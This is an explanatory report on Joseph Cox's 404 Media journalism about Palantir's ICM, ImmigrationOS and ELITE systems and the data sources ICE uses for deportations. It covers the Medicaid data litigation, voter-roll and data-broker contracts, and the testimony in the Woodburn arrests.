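# Joseph Cox's reporting on AI and data tools in US immigration enforcement

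## Joseph Cox, ICE and the Palantir contracts

Joseph Cox is a journalist who covers surveillance, hacking and the trade in personal data. In 2023 he and three colleagues from Motherboard, Vice's technology site, founded 404 Media, a small news outlet run by its reporters. Since early 2025 much of his work there has been about the software that US immigration agencies use to find, identify and arrest people.

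The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) includes Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which controls the borders and ports of entry, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which works inside the country. Within ICE, Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) carries out deportations, while Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) pursues crimes such as drug smuggling, human trafficking and child exploitation. Palantir, the company at the center of Cox's reporting, first worked for HSI and moved into deportation work in 2025, so the split between the two branches often comes up in arguments over its contracts.

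Palantir sells software that joins separate databases so users can search them together. The American Immigration Council's *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir, a New AI System* describes the company's two main products. Foundry combines very large data sets, from tax records to biometrics, and displays them in one place. Gotham, made for police and the military, traces connections between people, places and events.

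### Leaks, purchase records and testimony

Cox works from leaked internal material, government purchasing records and sworn testimony. In January 2026 he used all three in a story about ELITE, a Palantir tool that maps possible deportation targets. 404 Media called the findings the clearest link yet between Palantir's technology and ICE's activities on the ground.

Leaks show how a company or an agency describes a tool when it doesn't expect outsiders to read the description. Cox asks for them openly, in a note in his articles that invites Palantir and ICE employees to write to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, from a non-work device. But readers have to trust him that the material is real, and even a real design document can't show what officers later did with the tool. Palantir confirmed that the biggest leak of 2025 was real when a spokeswoman told him it was "unfortunate that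 this internal communication has leaked."

Readers don't need such trust to use purchasing records, since anyone can look them up. The records give a date, a price and a supplier, but they show what an agency ordered, which may differ from what it received. Some show only an intention to buy. In *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, Cox (2026) wrote only that ICE "plans to" pay. Testimony is the most direct evidence of actual use, because an officer describes under oath what he did and a lawyer for the other side can question him. It is also the narrowest source, usually limited to one operation as one witness remembers it.

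Cox offers little of his own opinion in these articles. In 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*, he explained in one sentence that he was publishing a full internal Palantir document because outsiders rarely see a technology company justify work this divisive. He retyped the text to protect the person who supplied it. His view shows more in what he places next to the official language. Directly after Palantir's stated hope of enabling "fair treatment" of immigrants, he wrote that ICE "continues to deport some people with no due process."

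### ICM, the investigators' database

Palantir told its staff in that document that it had worked with ICE since fall 2010. Its longest-running product at ICE is Investigative Case Management (ICM), where HSI agents keep their case files. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump’s Ravenous Appetite for Deportations* (2025) traces ICM to a $41 million contract that the Obama administration awarded in 2014. ICE renewed the contract in September 2022 for five more years, at about $90 million by the center's count.

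Cox's colleague Jason Koebler saw parts of a recent version of ICM in spring 2025. Koebler reported in *Inside a Powerful Database ICE Uses to Identify and Deport People* that an agent can filter people by hundreds of categories, including immigration status, country of origin, race, hair and eye color, scars and tattoos, "criminal affiliation," employer, Social Security number, bankruptcy filings and sightings by license plate readers. Agents can also combine categories. A source told Koebler that ICM can list, for example, everyone on a certain type of visa who came from a certain country, entered at a certain port and has a certain hair color. An agent can save a search as a "Person Lookout Query," and the system then sends an email when somebody new matches it.

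Koebler saw search fields and sample reports, which are good evidence of what ICM can do but much weaker evidence of how ICE picks people for arrest. The surveillance experts he consulted called that gap a major problem. His list of linked databases is partly out of date because it comes from a 2016 privacy impact assessment, a document in which a US agency explains what personal data a system collects and how the agency protects it. The assessment lists SEVIS, which holds records on people admitted with student visas, and FALCON, a Palantir analysis platform that HSI switched off in late 2022.

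The end of FALCON nearly confined Palantir to ICM for good. HSI replaced FALCON with RAVEn, a platform it was developing in-house. Palantir complained in its internal document that FALCON had almost 3,700 active users when HSI closed it, and that RAVEn had only a very small fraction of that number after five years of development. Palantir had reason to criticize the system that replaced its own, but the DHS inspector general later came to much the same view, according to *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026). HSI had spent more than $150 million on RAVEn, agents in six of the eleven field offices examined had largely stopped using it, and the agency had begun to shut it down.

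### ImmigrationOS

In late 2024, while RAVEn was struggling, HSI's leaders went back to Palantir. The public first learned of the result on April 16, 2025, when Cox reported in 404 Media's *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions* that ICE had bought changes to ICM the week before. The purchasing records listed the purpose as "complete target analysis of known populations." Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, read screenshots of the records for Cox and called the wording "intentionally vague corporate-speak." She also complained, in EPIC's *404 Media* (2025), that the terms "raise more questions than answers."

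ICE answered some of these questions a day later in *Investigative Case Management* (2025), a notice on the government's contracting site. The new system, ImmigrationOS, short for Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, would choose whom to arrest, with priority for affiliates of transnational criminal organizations, violent criminals and people who have overstayed a visa. It would also track, in near real time, who has left the country on their own, which ICE calls self-deportation, and manage cases from identification to removal, including the logistics of deportation. ICE wanted a prototype before September 25, 2025.

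The notice also shows that ICE avoided a competition by adding ImmigrationOS to the existing ICM order, citing "Urgency" as its legal authority. ICE argued that without the system's functions it could not properly carry out the president's executive orders on immigration. *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*, published by OrangeSlices AI, a site that follows federal technology purchases, puts the first payment at $30 million for five and a half months of work.

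Urgency should justify skipping competition only temporarily, but ICE went on to give a different reason. By June 2025 it was preparing to award Palantir another system without competition. Biometric Update's *ICE Advances Sole Source Deal With Palantir For New Surveillance Backbone* reports ICE's argument that Palantir had promised full deployment in ten months, against an estimated 18 to 24 for its competitors, and that its history with the agency's current systems made it uniquely qualified. In September ICE ordered continued support for ImmigrationOS, saying Palantir was the only possible source. ExecutiveGov's *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* notes that ERO was already using the system by then. OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) sole source support* puts that order at $29,898,236, so close to April's figure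 that it may be the same money under a new heading.

There is less doubt about the 2026 orders. A copy of a federal spending record at Voidly shows an $86.3 million order to Palantir in April for ERO's own case management system. According to Tang, ICE paid the company about $45.8 million more in June to modernize ICM. The April order, which pays for deportation work, is roughly twice the size of the entire 2014 ICM contract.

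### What Palantir told its staff

Cox published *Leaked* in 404 Media on April 17, 2025, the same day ICE posted its notice. The article draws on Slack messages and a page from Palantir's internal wiki. In one message, Akash Jain, the company's chief technology officer, told colleagues that Palantir had spent the previous few weeks building prototypes with ICE. He said the new administration's "focus on leveraging data to drive enforcement operations" had sped up the work.

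According to the wiki page, Palantir's developers joined a three-week programming sprint at HSI's Innovation Lab. The aim was to give immigration agents "improved awareness about the criminality and location" of people with a final order of removal, meaning those already ordered to leave the country. ICE liked the result and extended the work by about six months to cover targeting, self-deportation tracking and deportation logistics.

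ICE's notice quickly confirmed the leak, listing the same three functions under nearly the same names and on the same timetable. Palantir told its employees that the sprint would help ICE concentrate on "the most serious criminals," but ICE's list of priorities puts visa overstays, which are not in themselves crimes, next to violent criminals.

Palantir's managers prepared answers for employees to give friends and family who asked about the ICE work, and set up discussion groups on its ethics. The wiki page was part of the same effort. In it, Palantir conceded that supporting ERO was "substantially distinct from our historical scope." The company also warned that "there will be failures in the removal operations process," and that some risks were structural and unavoidable for anyone willing to do the work.

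Palantir's defense is roughly that immigration enforcement will happen with or without the company, and that its software should reduce mistakes. The company argues that agencies now rely on scattered records they don't trust, and that bad records lead to bad arrests. Its software is meant to check data quality and to update a person's file when their legal status improves as well as when it worsens. Shared data should also keep agencies from acting twice against the same person. Palantir summed up the benefits as "efficiency, transparency, and accountability," and said these were necessary for "fair treatment and legal protections," including due process. It added that it was helping ICE update its public privacy documents.

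Critics mostly don't dispute the value of better data, but they object to what ICE does with it. Schroeder told Cox that Palantir was "facilitating and enabling abuses" of rights that everyone in the US holds, citizen or not. Laura Rivera, a lawyer at the advocacy group Just Futures Law, pointed to a Maryland father whom the government had deported to a prison in El Salvador even though courts had decided he could stay. If officials could see the courts' decision and removed him anyway, no data-cleaning tool would have prevented it. Palantir's argument may well be right on its own terms, but the wiki has no count of wrong addresses or estimate of how many mistaken arrests the software would avert with which to test it.

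### Pressure from shareholders

The objections reached Palantir's investors in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *New York Pension Funds Scrutinize Palantir Over ICE Contract* (2026) reported that New York's public pension funds had $900 million of exposure to Palantir stock. The state's fund wrote to the company on January 23. In the letter, which appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NY State Common Retirement Fund responds regarding its investment in Palantir*, the fund raises only shareholder concerns, saying that firms tied to the controversy over immigration enforcement may face legal, operational and reputational risks that hurt their share prices.

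New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's finances and is a trustee of its pension funds, went further on February 4. His *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* asked the board to commission an independent study of the DHS contracts, including ERO's, and to publish whatever was not proprietary. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of the letter, Palantir took the position in 2020 that it would decline certain contracts because of the risk of "disproportionate immigration enforcement." Levine called the ERO work a reversal of that position. The wiki partly supports him, because Palantir used it to tell staff that the company was moving beyond HSI.

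The Washington Free Beacon's *NYC Comptroller Harasses Palantir Over ICE's Use Of Its Technology* replied that New York's own police department had spent millions on Palantir software. The spending is awkward for the city but doesn't affect whether the ERO contracts carry the risks Levine described. A shareholder proposal, *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2026), also asked for a published study of how customers use Palantir's products. Insiders control the company, as Levine's letter stressed, so outside investors have little power to force such a study.

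### Observers in the database

The most concrete evidence of how agents use ICM comes from a lawsuit in Maine, a story Cox did not break. ICE sent teams to the state on January 20, 2026 for Operation Catch of the Day, and residents followed and filmed them. On February 23, the legal group Protect Democracy sued DHS and its agencies in federal court on behalf of some of those residents. The group's case page, *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026), states the central claim that agents collected and kept records of observers' faces and license plates because the observers were exercising their First Amendment rights.

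The plaintiffs lost at first, when Judge John Woodcock refused an emergency order on March 23. Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* (2026) reports that he had no evidence that DHS kept a database of observers, and that ICE officials had disavowed the agents' actions.

Then the government had to hand over documents and let its agents testify. On October 2 the plaintiffs filed Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026). It describes how an agent, identified only as J.C., called the plaintiff Carlyn Williams and warned her that she could end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist. J.C. also created a record about her. The public version of the motion redacts the label he gave her, but the plaintiffs say the record led officers to detain Williams and her spouse at the border. They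 want the court to archive Williams's files in ICM and in TECS, a system that border officers use to screen travelers.

McKay (2026), in *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database*, summarizes further details that the magazine WIRED reported from the filings. J.C. allegedly made ICM profiles of six observers, while the government puts the number at eight. He tagged two people filmed in a parking lot as "Threat to Law Enforcement, Professional Protestor."

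DHS called the claim "meritless" and said the suit rested on the lie that DHS runs a database of "domestic terrorists." Even if no such database exists, an agent can open a file on an observer in ICM, which is a general case database. The government also argues that a few agents broke policy. Its own designated witness weakened that argument by testifying, according to the plaintiffs, that agents who lead observers back to their homes "are within their scope." Still, the evidence so far covers agents on only two of the 24 ICE teams in Maine. It is strong on the individual records but weak on any nationwide policy. NPR's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026) covers a separate suit over such a policy by the watchdog group Common Cause.

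None of this shows that Palantir itself compiled files on observers. But in its defense, the company treats bad data as the main danger, and that doesn't address what J.C. did if the plaintiffs are right that he entered the information deliberately.

### Visa vetting moves to Foundry

Palantir's share of ICE's records kept growing during the lawsuit. The next system set to move to Palantir holds the case records for visa screening, in which officials check applicants before they travel. ICE's *RFI* (2026) shows that the agency was still asking companies in May 2026 about taking over support for the system, and HigherGov's *VSPTS (Visa Security Program Tracking System)* lists a forecast contract of $5 million to $10 million. Kimery (2026) reported in *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* that ICE dropped the competition in October and chose to move the system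 onto Palantir's Foundry.

ICE's plan to seek competing bids is in its records. The evidence that ICE cancelled the plan is Kimery's reading of a five-page justification the agency published on October 7, and Tang's account of the cancellation relies on Kimery. By that account, the document gives no price, schedule or explanation of why ICE picked Palantir. The current contractor, Steampunk, gets $1.65 million to keep the old system running for up to two years while ICE decides who will carry out the move.

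The records have known faults. In 2022 the DHS inspector general sampled 120 visa files and found 13 without enough support for the analysts' conclusions. Failed data transfers had also left case notes incomplete. All three of the inspector general's recommendations were still open on October 9, 2026. Tang found nothing in the justification about checking the files once they reach Foundry.

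## Where the data comes from

Organizations that have nothing to do with deportation first collected most of the records that Palantir's software shows officers. A patient might give a hospital an address so that Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, will pay the bill, or a driver might give one to an insurer after a crash. ICE later obtains the file through an agreement with another agency or by paying a data broker, a company that collects personal records from many sources and sells access to them. Software then compares details such as names and birth dates to link the address to someone ICE wants to arrest.

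ICE set out to widen this supply early in the second Trump administration. In April 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Plans Central Database of Health, Labor, Housing Agency Data* described a plan to pool other departments' records and search them for targets. Cox later obtained stronger evidence, internal ICE material that names the sources of the addresses in ELITE, the map of possible deportation targets. He reported in 404 Media's *How Thomson Reuters Powers ICE and Palantir* that they include the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which runs Medicaid, and something called "CLEAR." For most other kinds of data, he has evidence only of a contract or a plan.

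### Immigration files and Medicaid

DHS already holds much of what the government knows about immigrants, so ICE doesn't have to ask another department for it. Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem* describes one such database, CIS2, which combines immigration records with data on removals and work permits. Files like these can show who is deportable, but they are less useful for finding people who have moved since filling in the form, whose newer address may appear on a recent medical bill.

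Medicaid data can include undocumented immigrants, even though they can't enroll in the federal program. Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025) explains that emergency Medicaid pays hospitals for treating eligible patients whatever their immigration status, and that some states cover people whom the federal program excludes. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the government had told enrollees that it wouldn't use their information for immigration enforcement.

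The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* describes how that changed. The states say the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs the program, secretly sent patient data to DHS in early June 2025. On July 9, CMS and DHS put the arrangement in a written agreement that gave ICE direct access to two CMS databases with records on more than 78 million people.

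The Associated Press broke this story, but Cox tried to get the agreement itself. 404 Media and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a nonprofit that defends journalists, each requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. CMS acknowledged 404 Media's request but produced nothing, and DHS didn't acknowledge it, so the outlet and the foundation sued in 2025, as 404 Media announced. The agreement became public through a different lawsuit, and Cox wrote about it in 404 Media's *Here is the Agreement Giving ICE Medicaid Patients' Data*.

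More than 20 states had sued by then, and the case went to Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco. In August 2025 he barred DHS from using those states' Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, though he did not consider it categorically unlawful for one agency to share such data with another. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, he objected that states, doctors and patients had relied on the old policy and that the agencies had dropped it without a reasoned decision. The agencies could fix this by going back and explaining the change, and in November they told the court they had done so.

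Chhabria's December 29 order let most of the plan go ahead. He found that sharing "basic biographical, location, and contact information" was "clearly authorized by law," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data*. The order covered only people in the country unlawfully. In the states that sued, it blocked sharing anything beyond the basic details, because the agencies couldn't say clearly what else they would share or why. ICE needs addresses to find people, so the government won the part that mattered most for arrests.

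The order took effect on January 6, 2026. The next day, CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, some of whom were in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens.

The states suspected a breach by March and asked the court to enforce its order. In April the National Health Law Program (2026), a group that defends health coverage for people on low incomes, filed its own suit for records on how much CMS had shared. At a hearing on April 30 the government agreed to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. U.S. Department of Health* (2026). Chhabria warned the government's lawyers that day that if it couldn't be "sufficiently careful," it couldn't use the information. He paused the sharing in late May, after officials admitted the improper transfers.

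ICE was supposed to delete the January file, but in July it became clear that the agency hadn't. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* described the new court filings. CMS had mistakenly sent ICE the same file again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. Alberto Briseno, a section chief at HSI, declared that staff had deleted this second copy and that nobody had used it for law enforcement. A wider search a day later found that half a dozen users still had the January file. Briseno knew of no further copies but conceded "technological difficulties" in promising that ICE had found every version.

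The states then revealed that ICE had also passed the January file to Palantir. When they asked how the government knew that its contractors had removed the data, they were told that ICE had shared the file in a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was no longer there. They also received a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file. Palantir told NPR that "the dataset in question was purged pursuant to government instruction." It also said that customers control their own data and that its employees see a dataset only to help integrate and analyze it.

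Palantir's statement may well be accurate, but deleting a file from a chat doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and ICE had just found six users with copies it thought were gone. Nothing in the filings NPR described shows that the file was in ELITE. Cox's ELITE material doesn't settle the matter either, because HHS runs many programs and the department's name alone doesn't show that an address came from Medicaid.

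While these errors were coming out, the government asked Chhabria for more data, potentially on every immigrant without permanent status, including people on valid visas. The states replied that an agency that couldn't identify the Medicaid records it already had was not entitled to more. Chhabria had planned to settle the question in August, but the hearing took place on September 3. *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (Becker's) reports that he ruled out access to data on people with valid, unexpired visas. He was also skeptical of allowing access to data on two other groups: people who came as children and are protected under the DACA program, and people with Temporary Protected Status, which the government grants when a home country is unsafe. "I don't understand the magic of permanently in that context," he said, since these people "are here lawfully." But he left the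 terms to the two sides, and *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* (Law360) says he was unsure how the order should apply to DACA.

The case leaves ICE with a legal right to a large number of addresses. It also shows that a limit on sharing does little if nobody can separate the permitted records from the forbidden ones before sending the file.

### Voter rolls

On August 25, 2026, Cox reported in 404 Media's *ICE Wants the Country’s Voter Data* that ICE was looking for a contractor to supply voter registration and voting history files from across the country. The government gave fraud as its reason for wanting the data. Cox doubted this, pointing to the administration's habit of citing fraud to justify large immigration operations.

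The notice was only a request for information, which doesn't commit an agency to anything. Democracy Docket's *Trump administration seeks private contractor to collect voter files nationwide* describes its terms. The contractor would collect publicly available files at least once a year from any jurisdiction HSI chose, up to all 50 states. The draft barred the contractor from picking places by their politics and generally barred data on party membership. If a state withholds voter data from commercial buyers but lets police have it, DHS would write a letter authorizing the contractor to collect it on the government's behalf. A week later, ICE forecast a price of $2 million to $5 million, according to FedScoop's *ICE tabs millions for analytics help to comb through voter data* (2026).

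By then, HSI had already obtained individual voter files from Texas and North Carolina, as Axios' *ICE obtains local voter files* (2026) reported in June. These files can include a person's address, date of birth and driver's license number. The access was small in scale and, as far as the evidence shows, for fraud cases.

The Justice Department was meanwhile planning to give DHS the fuller state voter data it had been collecting. OPB's *As DOJ prepares to share state voter data with DHS* (2026) describes a hearing in Rhode Island where Judge Mary McElroy asked the department's lawyer whether ICE would use the data to arrest people at home. He said no, and she asked whether he was sure. His assurance covered only the Justice Department's plan. ICE's own notice didn't specify which databases HSI would compare with the voter files, or whether HSI would share the results with other agencies.

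Even if ICE uses the files only to look for fraud, it can match them to the wrong people. In July DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the department had found more than 250,000 noncitizens registered to vote in four states, but he did not explain the count. David Becker, who runs the Center for Election Innovation & Research, says a White House official told him the count came from comparing voter rolls with commercial databases. Becker objects in Democracy Docket's *ICE backs off exclusive voter fraud contract with Thomson Reuters* that commercial data often has too little detail to identify a person exactly. The records of two people with the same name can then be merged, which can attach a stranger's immigration status to a citizen.

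### Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis

Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, sells CLEAR, a database for investigators. CLEAR can hold a person's address, phone records, Social Security number, vehicle registrations, marital status, household members and public social media. DHS says in its purchasing documents that it would be slower to identify targets linked to crime, terrorism and immigration fraud without this data.

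A former Palantir employee told Cox that FALCON, the Palantir platform HSI retired in 2022, used CLEAR. For ELITE, another Palantir tool, Cox's evidence is the single word "CLEAR" in ICE's material and two DHS sources who believe it means the Thomson Reuters product. One of them said, "I have to think it's the same CLEAR." That's a sensible reading, but neither source claimed to know, and Cox wrote only of "indications."

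Thomson Reuters wouldn't comment on that article. It offered information that Cox could use but not attribute to the company, and when he refused those terms it said it couldn't correct "the misstatements we believe you may make." It didn't say what those misstatements were. The clearest statement of its position at the time was an internal message that the Minnesota Star Tribune had obtained, in which an executive wrote that the company bans customers from using CLEAR to find undocumented immigrants "who have not committed crimes."

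404 Media's *ICE to Pay Thomson Reuters $125 Million to Find ‘Voter Fraud’*, published in July 2026, revealed a much larger planned purchase. According to the procurement record, the purchase was meant to address voter fraud, immigration fraud and national security, and the company could let ICE continuously monitor millions of people. This time Thomson Reuters responded, telling 404 Media that its services support investigations into crimes such as child exploitation, trafficking and financial crime, and that it prohibits using CLEAR to track people for deportation "solely on the basis of the individual's immigration status." In August ICE gave up the exclusive deal and opened the work to other bidders, though Thomson Reuters could still win it.

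Thomson Reuters' rule makes sense for an officer who logs in to CLEAR and types a name. It is much harder to apply when CLEAR's addresses appear on another company's map, where an officer can see them without searching CLEAR. If Cox's sources are right about ELITE, Thomson Reuters would have to police what ICE does in Palantir's software, and it hasn't explained how it would.

Some Thomson Reuters staff and investors aren't satisfied either. More than 200 employees signed a letter about the contracts after officials killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti during an immigration operation in Minnesota. A former employee says in a lawsuit that the company fired her for speaking out (404 Media, *Thomson Reuters Fired Worker For Speaking Out About ICE, Former Employee Says*). A Canadian union that owns shares in the company has demanded an independent study of its effect on human rights. The union's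 proposal relies heavily on Cox's findings (404 Media, *Thomson Reuters Shareholders Demand Investigation into ICE Contracts*), so it puts pressure on the company but adds no new evidence.

LexisNexis sells a similar product, Accurint, which lets investigators search people, addresses, phone numbers and criminal records and load the results into mapping software. The procurement records that Cox found in August 2026 describe a plan to pay the company millions of dollars more for "continued access" to data that ICE can feed into a Palantir platform. The word "continued" shows that ICE was already a customer. The intended users include ERO, the deportation branch. The records are good evidence that ICE wants to combine the two companies' products, but weaker evidence that it has already done so.

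Brokers may also sell ICE data that a court has stopped it from getting from the tax agency. Many undocumented people pay tax under an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number because they have no Social Security number, so a list of these numbers can help identify people who might be deportable. In 404 Media's *ICE Appears to Be Buying Immigrants’ Tax Identifiers from a Data Broker*, Cox described a contract worth nearly $10 million for records related to these numbers. Senator Ron Wyden called the purchase "a clear end-around" of tax privacy law and of the court ruling against data sharing by the tax agency. The contract exists, but Cox wrote only that ICE "appears" to be buying the identifiers.

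### Insurance claims, license plates and phones

Cox's strongest evidence of actual use concerns ISO ClaimSearch, a database that insurers use to catch fraud and police use to trace stolen cars. It covers more than 1.8 billion insurance claims and 58 million medical bills, with names, addresses, phone numbers and license plates. Cox reported in 404 Media's *ICE Is Searching a Massive Insurance and Medical Bill Database* that agents were using it to find people they wanted to deport, according to internal ICE material he saw. Someone who avoided Medicaid for fear of ICE could still appear in the database after a car accident.

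License plate readers are cameras that record the plate, time and location of each passing car, so their data can show where a car is usually parked overnight. ICE gets this data under a contract with Thomson Reuters, according to LawNext's *The Legal Tech Giants Powering ICE* (2026). ICE also told all ERO staff about Mobile Companion, a Motorola app that searches plate scans and can combine them with CLEAR. ICE also gets plate data through local police. 404 Media reported that Florida's wildlife conservation officers were searching thousands of Flock's cameras for ICE. Immigration Analytics' *ICE License Plate Readers* (November 2026) summarized an investigation that found ICE officers scanning plates at random despite DHS privacy limits, while the agency moved to extend its nationwide plate data contract.

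Phones provide a more continuous record of people's movements. Cox reported in September 2025 that ICE planned to buy two products from the company Penlink, Tangles and Webloc, and by January 2026 he had material explaining how they work. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Tool to Monitor Phones in Entire Neighborhoods* describes a system that finds the phones in a city block and tracks them over time, for example from a workplace to a home. The data covers hundreds of millions of phones. 404 Media reported that an internal ICE legal analysis, which is not a court ruling, concluded that officers can search the data without a warrant.

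Cox has shown what ICE bought and what the purchase lets it do, but not that any particular arrest began with a phone's location. The evidence against CBP is stronger, because an internal DHS document that 404 Media obtained shows that CBP tracked phones using location data from the online advertising industry.

### The leaked list of tools

Many of these products appear in a 12-page list that 404 Media published in July 2026 with its article *Leaked Document Shows the Surveillance Tech at ICE’s Fingertips*. HSI's intelligence office produced the list, which names 115 systems and tells staff how to request access to each. It includes Accurint and ISO ClaimSearch, as well as Locate X, which finds the phones that were inside a chosen area, and a travel database with more than a billion records of past and future airline trips. Techdirt's *404 Media Scores Leaked Document Detailing The Dozens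 Of Surveillance Tools* (2026) points out that the list also includes consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. DHS replied only that ICE uses technology to investigate crime and support its operations, like other law enforcement agencies.

The list dates from May 2024, so some subscriptions may have lapsed. It leaves out ELITE, ImmigrationOS and the face recognition app Mobile Fortify. An entry shows that staff could ask for access, often with a separate account or a manager's approval, but not how often anyone used the tool or whether officers checked a result before acting on it.

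ISO ClaimSearch was already on the list in 2024, under the Biden administration, which suggests that the deportation searches Cox reported in 2025 relied on access ICE had arranged earlier. ICE already had access to much of the data before the current campaign began, and it needed no new law or database to use that data for deportations.

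## ELITE, the map used to choose where to make arrests

ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement) puts many of these addresses on a map that ICE's deportation officers can open on their phones. Cox revealed the tool on January 15, 2026 in 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which reported that ICE uses it to find places where many people it might detain could be living. At the end of that month, 404 Media published *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, a retyped version of the guide he used for the story.

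### From the map to a target list

An officer begins at the "Geospatial Lead Sourcing Tab," a map with filters under labels such as "Bios & IDs," "Location," "Operations" and "Criminality." People who match appear as pins. 404 Media reported that the officer can select them one at a time or draw a shape and select people inside it. The shape can be as large as a neighborhood, according to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest*. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of the guide, ELITE also has a heat map, exportable target lists and links to the systems where ICE keeps its case and detention data.

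Each person on the map has a dossier. Cox (2026) reports in *USA*, a reposted version of his January article, that the dossier contains a name, a photo, a date of birth, a full address and an Alien Number, the code that the government assigns to each immigrant. It also shows an address confidence score out of 100 and which agency or company supplied the address. Officers build a list of people, supervisors approve the selections, and a team makes the arrests.

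The guide describes ELITE as a tool for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets." Drawing a shape on a map is an odd way to find them, since the user chooses an area first and then gets everyone in it who passes the filters. Strict filters could still produce a short list of serious offenders, but loose ones would produce a list of everyone in the area whom ICE has some reason to look at.

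The guide also has an exception for "special operations," which target "groups of pre-defined aliens" chosen by ICE's leadership. ICE can turn off the normal safeguards for these operations.

Neither Palantir nor DHS answered Cox's requests for comment on the January story. In *Repression as a service*, the blogger John Skiles Skinner (2026) later quoted Palantir as warning that ELITE is "not for mass prioritization of locations." Skinner treats this as a warning label on the software, but it looks more like a reply to Cox, because the rest of the quotation repeats a sentence from Cox's article almost word for word. Senator Ron Wyden took the opposite view of the tool, telling Cox that agents were reportedly picking people to deport "the same way you'd choose a nearby coffee shop."

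### What the score measures

Cox found two example scores in the guide, 98.95 and 77.25. The score depends on where the address came from and how recent the data is, so the first address must have a better source than the second, newer data, or both.

The score doesn't measure whether ICE may deport the person. A naturalized citizen who gave a government agency her new address last month could have a higher score than a man with a deportation order whose last known address is five years old. It would also be a mistake to treat a score of 77.25 as a 77 percent chance that the person lives there, unless ICE has checked how often people turn out to live at addresses with that score. ICE has not published any such results. It also pays private investigators and bounty hunters to help verify addresses, which suggests that it doesn't rely on the score alone.

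### The part that is AI

DHS has to publish an inventory of its uses of AI, which lists ELITE under the title *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. According to the entry, commercial language models extract addresses from rap sheets (records of a person's arrests and convictions) and warrants, and put them into a standard format. Officers otherwise have to do this by hand from documents that are hard to read. DHS states that ELITE uses language models for nothing else. The entry doesn't mention the map or the confidence score.

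If that's accurate, most of what worries ELITE's critics is ordinary database software. A person with no criminal record has no rap sheet for a model to process, so their pin would come from another source, such as a health agency or a data broker.

DHS says ELITE went into operation on June 7, 2025, but many officers seem to have received it later. In *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, an investigation for The Intercept, Loftus (2026) describes it as a new app on deportation officers' phones during the winter surge in Minneapolis.

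### What ICE paid for

Purchasing records link the name ELITE to a $29.9 million Palantir agreement, according to *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*, from the news aggregator Particle. The figure matches the $29,898,236 that ICE committed to ImmigrationOS support in September 2025. The *Palantir factsheet* (2026) from the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organization, dates ELITE to the same month. The agreement and the ImmigrationOS commitment are therefore probably the same order, which would make ELITE part of the ImmigrationOS work.

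That isn't certain, because AFSC lists ELITE and ImmigrationOS as separate additions to ICM. *From Records to Raids*, by the legal analysts Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), also calls the contractual relationship unresolved. And if ELITE was running in June, the date DHS gives, ICE had some version of it before the September order, presumably under the April order for ImmigrationOS.

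### The Woodburn arrests

The best evidence of how officers use the map comes from Oregon. ICE began an operation around Portland on September 27, 2025. It lasted until March 1, involved more than 100 federal officers and led to over 1,100 arrests across the state, according to OPB's *Portland immigration operation spanned months, included 100 ICE agents* (2026). ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, said Oregon's sanctuary law, which forbids using state and local resources for immigration enforcement, had made the operation necessary.

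On October 30, agents arrested at least 31 people in Woodburn, a largely Latino city where many farmworkers live. The Daily Beast's *ICE Agents Bare Surveillance Tech Use in Deportation Frenzy* reports that the city council declared a local state of emergency because residents were too afraid to go to work or school. One person arrested was a woman whom court papers call M-J-M-A-. ICE moved her to Tacoma, Washington, and her lawyers went to court the same day. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered the government to bring the officers involved in her arrest to a hearing, where they had to answer questions under oath about their methods.

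A deportation officer identified as J.B. described ELITE as "basically a map of the United States" and compared it to Google Maps. His testimony appears in 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*, which draws on a transcript the outlet bought. J.B. said officers use the map to judge how many possible targets are in an area and prefer areas with more of them. He said that if a house has a single pin and only about a 10 percent chance that the person lives there, "you're not going to go there."

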